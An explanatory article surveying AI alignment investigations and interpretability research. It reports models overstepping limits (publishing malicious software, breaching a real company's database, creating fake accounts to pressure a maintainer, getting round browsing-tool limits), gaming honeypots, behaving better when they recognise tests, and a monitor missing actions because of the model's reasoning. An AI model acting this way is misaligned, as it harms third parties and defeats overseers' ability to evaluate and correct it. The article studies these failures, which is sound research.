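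In a fuller assessment published in September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. By then it had found a fourth incident, which it examined only briefly. It studied the first three by reading the transcripts, interrupting them with questions, rerunning them from chosen points with altered evidence, and examining the models' activations. The three models had gone wrong in different ways.

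Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository and used credentials from one of the machines that installed it to enter a real company's database. To find out whether the model could have recognised that the systems were real, researchers showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real only about 1% of the time. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but something about the situation biased it.

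The researchers then strengthened the evidence just before the model committed to its plan. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without the stronger evidence. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. A line stating unambiguously that the host was on the live internet did stop the model from uploading the software by its original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

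The model's answers also depended on who would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions, but 27% when researchers described the question as private. When it admitted some risk and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

Anthropic suspects that part of the bias came from momentum. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between.

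Activations provided weaker evidence. Researchers used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, on 234 actions where the model had written that its environment was simulated. For 44 of them, the descriptions suggested that the model took the environment to be real. Because these tools can produce false descriptions, Anthropic concludes only that the results "weakly suggest" a gap between the model's statements and its internal state.

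Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, even though it had plainly written that the company was real. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, with the model acting against it in about 69% of reruns without that evidence and 67% with it. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading data. An explicit prohibition cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have been wrong about whether it had permission, which it had barely considered. When researchers replayed key moments, it questioned its authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

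An internal research model came closest to ordinary confusion. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, reached the wrong answer, and later stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. But when researchers reran the transcript from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original transcript alone would have made it look more careful than it was. However, when researchers added an option to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every rerun from the point where its original target went offline.

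Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. It said it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about reruns and activations. That ranking is hard to accept for Mythos 5, because the reruns provided some of the best evidence that its written reasoning was a poor guide to its behaviour.

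The new diagnosis also changed the remedy. Isolating the test network would have prevented the incidents without changing the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on more tasks that teach a model to respect limits. Some of these tasks are impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. On a bias scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the retrained version averaged about 2.8 and the final Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic had left earlier versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. Anthropic still hasn't found the root cause of the bias.

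### A second incident and some smaller ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar incident when it tested Mythos 5 and deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

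Anthropic and AISI investigated separately and published their findings on the same day in October. Anthropic examined one transcript in depth, then turned to the other eight. AISI built simulated versions of the test, analysed the model's reasoning in them and asked it what the task allowed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

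A mistaken belief can't easily explain those attacks, although the question may have made the model consider harm that it would otherwise have ignored. Models from other companies produced similar results, so the problem isn't specific to Anthropic's training.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether later models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

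Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data without the required token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

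A summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026) adds that the cases arose in ordinary work such as web searches and data collection. Anthropic attributes most of them to persistence, meaning that when the model can't finish a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer statements of what the model was allowed to do might have prevented some of the cases, which is close to the shutdown study's diagnosis. But users set ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and automatic monitoring. Outsiders can't easily check the diagnosis because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request.

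### Telling confusion from a harmful aim

If a confused model and a model with a harmful aim would be equally likely to take an action, the action isn't evidence for either explanation. Investigators have to change something that would affect the two models differently. Suppose a confused model would stop nine times out of ten after learning the truth, and a model with a harmful aim only three times out of ten. The odds in favour of confusion would then triple if the model stopped and fall to a seventh of what they were if it carried on.

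In practice nobody knows these probabilities, and a model trying to hide a harmful aim might stop when corrected. If it stopped as often as a confused model would, the test would not distinguish between the two. The test is therefore most useful when the model carries on after being corrected, as Mythos 5 often did.

Investigators can also look at the pattern of mistakes. A model that is honestly confused should interpret evidence in much the same way whether or not its task depends on the answer, and should answer questions the same way whoever is listening. Mythos 5 was inconsistent in both ways. But in the incident Anthropic studied in September, it never tried to conceal its actions, and everything it did served its task. Neither "confused" nor "harmful" describes it well. The best explanation is that it pursued the task with too little regard for whether its assumptions were true.

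Other investigations have found motives that don't fit either label. In the whistleblowing experiment from *Why did my model do that*, Kimi K2.5 disclosed its client's surveillance work in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, but in 11% when it was going to landlords. The rates were 23% for a regulator and 29% for a reporter, who should have received more disclosures than investors or the board if ethical concern were the only motive. The model seems to have responded partly to who stood to lose money. In another case, DeepSeek R1 deceived people to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had invented and placed in its history.

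The researchers had no record of the model's true motives to check their answers against. They consider the closest substitute to be agreement between methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

A developer can use some methods that outsiders lack, such as searching its training records and retraining a model from an earlier point, as Anthropic did. But it also has a stake in the answer, and Anthropic's first explanation was the more flattering one. To its credit, Anthropic corrected it within six weeks. Its investigation still relied heavily on language models to grade answers, and on a Claude model to simulate the responses of computer systems in longer reruns. These models can share the fault under investigation or be misled by it. One of Anthropic's monitors, based on Claude Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because Mythos 5's reasoning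 had led it to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Outsiders can check part of this work. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to other transcripts and to employees. AISI has no stake in Claude's reputation, although it does have a stake in how people judge its own test. AISI's finding that Mythos 5 justified its actions badly is more convincing because Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a different incident.

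Neither investigation can establish whether the model was sincere. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give its account of its reasoning.

Evaluators don't have to settle this to follow the advice of Järviniemi and colleagues, who recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. In Anthropic's simulated replications of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and in every one of those runs its reasoning treated the systems or the people as fake. Evaluators who dismissed harmful behaviour on those grounds would have dismissed all of those runs. That reasoning was correct in the simulation, but the model had reasoned the same way when it was acting on the real internet.

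## Does the model know that it is being tested?

Mythos 5 attacked real systems while treating them as fake. Evaluators have a different problem when a model correctly recognises a test and behaves well only for that reason, because its good behaviour is then poor evidence of how it will treat real users.

Suppose a model would take a harmful action in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see harm in only 2% of tests. If it recognises every test, evaluators will see no harm and won't be able to tell the model from one that is safe everywhere.

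Anthropic chose for this reason not to publish the full results of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the explanation from the model's system card, the developer's published report on its tests of a new model. Haiku 4.5 had often written that the scenarios were tests. All the scenarios were variants of three stories, so Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised many others as tests without saying so.

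Other companies' models do the same. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's model Muse Spark named two testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR, in its chain of thought and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". A honeypot is a test that tempts a model to misbehave when it appears that no one is watching.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to be Anthropic's best-behaved model so far. But Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo, which had tested the model, could not rule out that its low rates of deception came partly from evaluation awareness. Anthropic's researchers therefore asked a question they could study: would the model still behave well if it stopped recognising the tests?

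### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers first looked for what training had changed. They ran an early snapshot of the model and the final version on the same tests, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activation had grown most. Several concerned fake or fictional content. The researchers picked out four, which they labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". On one set of honeypots, they measured activations only while the model read the prompt, so those activations could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about being in a test.

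Some changes suggested that the model's values had really improved. For example, a feature for mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters had become less active.

The researchers also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, by replacing the new model's score for each possible next word with

amplified score = new + α(new − old)

If a word's score is 1 in Sonnet 4 and 3 in Sonnet 4.5, its amplified score with α = 1 is 5. The amplified model's output mentioned the test more often and earlier, sometimes in scenarios where Sonnet 4.5's output had not mentioned it. Sonnet 4.5's scores may therefore have favoured such mentions even when its output contained none.

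To find out whether this awareness affected the model's behavior, the researchers suppressed it by steering the model away from fourteen directions, one at a time, at every position in the text. Ten of the directions were features from the sparse autoencoder, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

The main test consisted of 100 honeypots. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on the test in more than 80% of them and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the fourteen directions made such remarks less common, and suppressing some of them also led to misbehaviour. The effect differed between sets of tests:

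| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, without steering | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with test awareness suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8–9% figure is the highest that any direction produced. Most produced between 1% and 5%, or nothing. Even the highest was below Sonnet 4's rate of about 11% on the same honeypots, and Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time on the sabotage test. So test awareness accounts for some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but probably not for most of its improvement over Sonnet 4.

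An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and with some directions suppressed it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 worked for a company whose methods it had been leaking to students. Emails revealed that a compliance scan might soon find the evidence, and that the model could delete the files without leaving a record during a maintenance window. Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete them and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction that represents testing, it finished its routine tasks and deleted the files. The model may therefore have refused originally partly because it recognized the test without saying so. But the steered model deleted the files without writing any reasoning about them, which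 is unusual when these models misbehave without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made it take every available action without thinking about the ethics, or made it reason less well.

The researchers repeated the experiment in longer audits, where another model invents a scenario and responds to the tested model's actions. When they suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged that training a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE" would break the rules, then did it. Steering generally made the model more willing to go along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, but the model did not start to pursue harmful aims of its own.

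Google DeepMind stressed that the best steering direction came from a pair of prompts, which took little effort to produce. In the longer audits, however, the sparse autoencoder's "fake or suspicious content" feature was one of the two directions that clearly increased several kinds of bad behaviour, along with the direction for fictional scenarios. The sparse autoencoder was also useful before any steering, because it showed the researchers that features for fakery had grown, without their having to look for those features specifically.

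### Did the direction carry anything else?

Steering can change behaviour by damaging the model, so the researchers also suppressed ten random features from the sparse autoencoder at the same strength. This reduced remarks about testing by less than the targeted steering did, and caused no misbehaviour on the honeypots. The comparison is less exact for the directions derived from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not scale them to the same length as the random ones. Still, it is good evidence that steering this strongly in an arbitrary direction does not make Sonnet 4.5 misbehave.

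A harder problem is that a direction for test awareness may also contain something about good behaviour. Suppose the first of two numbers in an activation represents "this is a test" and the second represents "be careful to act ethically". If the researchers' direction is (1, 1), subtracting it lowers both. The model may then misbehave because it has become less ethical, and it would have done so even if it still recognised the test. Comparing the results with those from random directions can't rule this out, because random directions are unlikely to contain much of either idea.

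Anthropic admits that it can't rule out this explanation, but considers it less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, and the texts that activate the features don't seem to be about ethics. That is reasonable, but some of the directions give reason to doubt it. The "fake or suspicious content" feature makes the model more likely to write words like "fraud", so suppressing it could make the model less wary of a dishonest scheme, whether or not it thinks the scheme is real. One pair of prompts contrasts an AI in a test with an AI talking to a user, so steering away from the test also steers towards ordinary conversation, where models tend to be agreeable. In the example with the leaked files, the steered response began with "I'd be happy to help".

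Steering with any of the directions reduced the model's remarks about testing, but only some directions caused misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that a model may represent tests in several ways, some of which affect its behaviour and others only what it writes about tests. The results are hard to interpret because the same pattern would appear if only some of the directions also contained ideas about ethics. A stronger control would be to find a direction for ethical caution, remove that component from each testing direction, and steer again with what is left.

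Anthropic also looked for a connection in unsteered behaviour. The researchers took 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot, excluded those that mentioned a test, and checked whether the four features predicted which of the rest were harmful. The features did, but only weakly. This suggests that the effect isn't purely a product of steering, but also that these features explain little of why the model behaves well in one run and badly in another.

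Researchers can study the method more cleanly in a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes such a project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, in which the team trained models to act differently in tests. One of them, an open model, learned to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, when it thought it was being tested. Steering against test awareness made it write code as it would for real users, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with testing. Type hints are neither ethical nor unethical, so even if the direction also captured ideas about ethics, that would not easily explain this result. The researchers had also taken the direction from the original model, before it learned to add type hints in tests.

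This is good evidence that steering can reveal how a model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. It is weaker evidence about Sonnet 4.5, because nobody deliberately trained that model to recognise tests, and it may represent them internally in a more complicated way.

Even if the direction represented only that the model recognised a test, the result does not mean that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its evaluators. Anthropic notes that recognising a test might remind a model of its ethical principles. A person who realises that a workplace scenario is an ethics exercise may think harder about ethics without wanting to deceive anyone. But evaluators have a problem either way, because real situations won't always contain that reminder.

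### Turning activations into sentences

The Sonnet 4.5 researchers had to work with labelled features or with directions they had chosen themselves, but the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic later used to investigate Mythos 5 require neither. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains two language models to work together. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the reconstructor succeeds, the text must have preserved much of the information in the activation.

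The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. The researchers insert the activation into the prompt where the numbers representing a word would normally go, and the verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor has only the model's early layers, up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the paragraphs, and a final step converts its activations at the end of the text into a guess at the original activation.

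At first the verbaliser produces nonsense, because it has never been given an activation from the middle of a model in place of a word. The researchers start with a simpler task, in which they cut passages of text off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be thinking about at each cut. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the activations at those points, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activations from the descriptions.

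In the main stage of training, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training rewards those that lead to the most accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor learns at the same time, by comparing its guesses with the originals. If h is an activation and ĥ is the guess, both try to reduce the average of

|h − ĥ|²

which is the squared distance between the two. To see how much of the variation among activations the text captures, the researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

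share explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the share of the error removed is 0.7. The simpler task usually brings this share to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

None of this requires the text to be true or even readable. The two models could have developed a private code in which, say, paragraph order carried information. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the paragraphs, reworded them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

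### What Claude Opus 4.6 left unsaid

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for unstated test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and that Kyle is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and in the example they examined, its reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbaliser described one activation as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

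To see how common this was, the researchers sampled 50 random positions from each of the model's responses and had another model grade the descriptions at those positions. They counted a response as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

The measure counts a response as aware if the grader flags even one description, so small errors add up. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, the measure would flag about 5% of responses in which the model suspected nothing. To check how often the measure flags real use, the researchers applied it to 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming. It flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

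The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests. On 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it was being tested. Some were ordinary measures of ability, such as a set of difficult science questions. The descriptions sometimes named the benchmark.

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure responded to things that should affect that belief. The measure was higher on tests than in real use, rose when they steered the model towards a direction for testing, and fell when they steered away from it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts from eleven sets of tests to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who wanted to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven sets, although several of the differences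 were small enough to be chance.

These checks support comparisons between tests, but they don't give the 5% figure an absolute meaning. If the measure flags 20% of responses, it doesn't follow that the model recognised the test in 20% of them. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 openly mentioned a test in more responses than the measure flagged. These remarks took up a small part of a long response, so the 50 positions often missed them.

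Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with evaluators asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. The question might lead the model to notice clues it had overlooked at the time, and a deceptive model might lie.

### Can the text be trusted?

A verbaliser is a language model, and its output can contain invented details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied theirs to a passage about Korean history, its output described the passage as citing a particular historical record. The record was relevant, but the passage didn't mention it. Such errors were common, and further training did not make them rarer.

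The researchers found that the verbaliser was right about a passage's general subject more often than about names or quotations, and that claims it repeated at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But these findings all concern claims about the text that the model was reading, which anyone can check. They might not hold for claims about what the model suspects.

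A serious objection to the findings on test awareness is that the verbaliser might add the word "benchmark" itself. An activation might represent only that the text is a chemistry question with four possible answers, and the verbaliser, which started as a copy of Opus 4.6, has learned that such questions often come from benchmarks. Making the question more realistic would not settle the matter, because the verbaliser would not associate a chatty message from a chemist with benchmarks either. The steering experiment is a better check because it changes the activations directly. It shows that the verbaliser can detect a direction for testing, but not how often it reports one that isn't there.

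Evidence from outside the autoencoder is therefore especially valuable. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to that language long before the model used it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

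The researchers have also changed a model's behaviour by editing a description. They told Opus 4.6 that it would earn a reward for even numbers, then asked for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of one activation, had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This suggests that the description captured something the model was using, although the original behaviour was fragile and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

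The team also tested the method on an investigation with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. AI agents then had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. Agents that used the autoencoder could succeed without seeing the training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help.

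The comparison favours the new method in some ways. The researchers trained both autoencoders on a layer where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and investigators of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The natural language autoencoder also started as a copy of the trained Haiku, so it had already learned about the fictional study. Investigators of a real model could make a copy too, but this may explain part of the new method's lead.

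Agents that used the autoencoder did not find significantly more of the individual biases. When an agent could search only the early training data, which contained the fictional study, it often found the study almost immediately, and the autoencoder did not help.

### Test awareness in newer models

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effect on its behaviour had so far been modest. The trend may not be uniform, since some measurements conflict. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that Anthropic found more spoken test awareness than in Opus 4.7, but that one set of audit data showed the opposite.

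By September, Anthropic was using natural language autoencoders in its reviews of new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an AI investigator that read transcripts and descriptions of the model's activations, looking for places where the two differed. In one long scenario, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. It handled this well, encouraging the user to rely on friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation referred to grading, but the descriptions repeatedly presented the conversation as a scored exercise.

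Test awareness did not always go with good behaviour. In some transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model thought it was in a fake environment that gave it a chance to do something unauthorised, and it took the chance anyway. In others, it seemed to realise that it was being tested on whether it would refuse a request, and it complied. Evaluators who assume that awareness always makes a model look safer than it is would misread these cases. A model that thinks nothing is real may be more careless than it would be with real users. These examples don't show how common either pattern is, because most came from an early snapshot and the investigator read only transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

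Anthropic has since published rates of test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge scored transcripts of Mythos 5.2's audits from 1 to 10 for this awareness. A score of at least 6 means that the model's internals connected its awareness to a definite choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

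cheema objects that these figures don't tell readers how far to discount the results of the audit. A model could treat a scenario as a test and choose to be more careful, less careful, or merely more explicit about its reasoning. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. In the Sonnet 4.5 study, it had at least reported how often the model misbehaved with and without steering.

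Outsiders can't steer Anthropic's models, but they can change the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a honeypot in which Claude models cheat at a task and added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

The line might work partly as a hint that cheating is unwelcome. But Fable 5.1 received the same hint, so the newer model at least responds to it much more strongly. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single honeypot, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

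They still make Fable 5.2's low rates of cheating elsewhere harder to interpret. On peralice's wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a honeypot. peralice tentatively thinks Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

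## What have narrow questions shown about how models think?

Researchers also ask narrow questions to learn how models work, rather than to explain misbehaviour. Several of these studies use poetry, trivia, maths or chess, where a model's output is fairly easy to check.

### Does a model plan its rhymes?

A language model writes a rhyming line one word at a time. It could write whatever makes sense and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose the rhyme before starting the line and write towards it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) investigated which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

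Researchers gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace the choice of "rabbit", they used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They worked backwards from "rabbit" to the features that had contributed most to it. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise.

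The researchers tested this by changing the features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit", and it also changed the words in between, dropping the comparison that led up to the animal. They then suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" at one position in the text at a time, which affected the ending only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

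The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have missed the plan. They also say their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are cases where it worked.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, because Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder are private. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the Plan?*, 2026) tried a simpler version on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They steered at a single position, using the difference-of-means direction between first lines with two different rhymes. Steering at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme in every model.

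That result alone doesn't show planning. A model that improvised would also use the first line's last word to choose a rhyme, so changing that word's activations would change the rhyme either way. In a better test, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill the gap. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model has no information that the next word should rhyme with "brick". Yet all the models supplied words from the right rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line were already leading towards the rhyme.

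Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less sign of this in Qwen3 models. Steering changed the rhyme in the larger models (8 to 14 billion parameters). But when the researchers kept the middle of a steered line and let the model finish it without steering, it went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because they used only examples where the model had rhymed successfully. The two findings are compatible if the words in the middle of a line favour a rhyme without committing the model to it.

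Researchers have had more trouble reproducing the role of the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on three families of open models and could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of completions in Gemma 3 27B, but it had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

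The line break in the Llama model may therefore contain information about the rhyme only because the model attends to the rhyme word from there, without using that information later. The 63% figure is also rough, since it comes from five pairs of prompts with rates between 40% and 90%. But Maar and colleagues had already found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, so the difference between models is probably real.

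In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the effect in four models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering worked only at the end of the prompt, right before the rhyme. Replacing all the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when Jacopin left them alone. Jacopin considers this a limit on the scope of the original finding, not a refutation, because the models and transcoders were far smaller than Anthropic's.

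### Does a model register what it knows?

When asked about someone it has no information on, a chatbot may admit this or make something up. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model registers that it doesn't recognise a name. They tested two Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a person, film, song or city as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

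The researchers then searched sparse autoencoders for features that separated the two groups, using a simple score:

score = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that is active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75 (0.80 − 0.05). To find features for unknown names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four subjects, so that one that worked only for athletes, say, would rank low. The top "unknown" feature in the smaller model responds to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

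Steering with the "unknown" feature made the smaller model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the "known" feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The researchers traced part of the mechanism to attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name. These heads pay less attention to the name when the "unknown" feature is active.

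They had to steer with a push about twice the size of the activations themselves, so it is difficult to tell how much the feature matters in normal use. They got better evidence by altering the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the "unknown" direction, which sharply reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The labels are also imperfect, since a model can guess a fact about something it doesn't know.

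The features came from a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't yet been trained as a chatbot. They still controlled refusals in the chatbot, so chat training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This helps explain why the model, when asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous paper he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features, even though the model didn't have the answer. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, the model refused instead. The match with Gemma isn't complete, because activating Claude's features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make it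 refuse to name Michael Jordan's sport.

A model can also have the right answer and fail to give it. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they began each question with a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The researchers considered three explanations. The statement might change which option the model represents as correct. The model might select the correct option and then switch to the other one just before answering. Or something might disrupt the selection itself.

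A feature that normally marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model usually still represented the right answer. But the attention heads that normally pick out that option no longer did so reliably, which rules out the model switching its answer just before responding. The researchers traced the disruption to features involved in refusing harmful requests. Suppressing one of these features raised accuracy to 93%.

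The 48.1% score is about what guessing would give. Deliberately choosing the wrong option would give a score close to zero, so the result looks more like interference from a refusal mechanism than a planned lie, although feigning ignorance would also give a score of about half. The base model still got every question right after the harmful statements. The researchers don't know whether later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one, and they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

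### What does training add to a base model?

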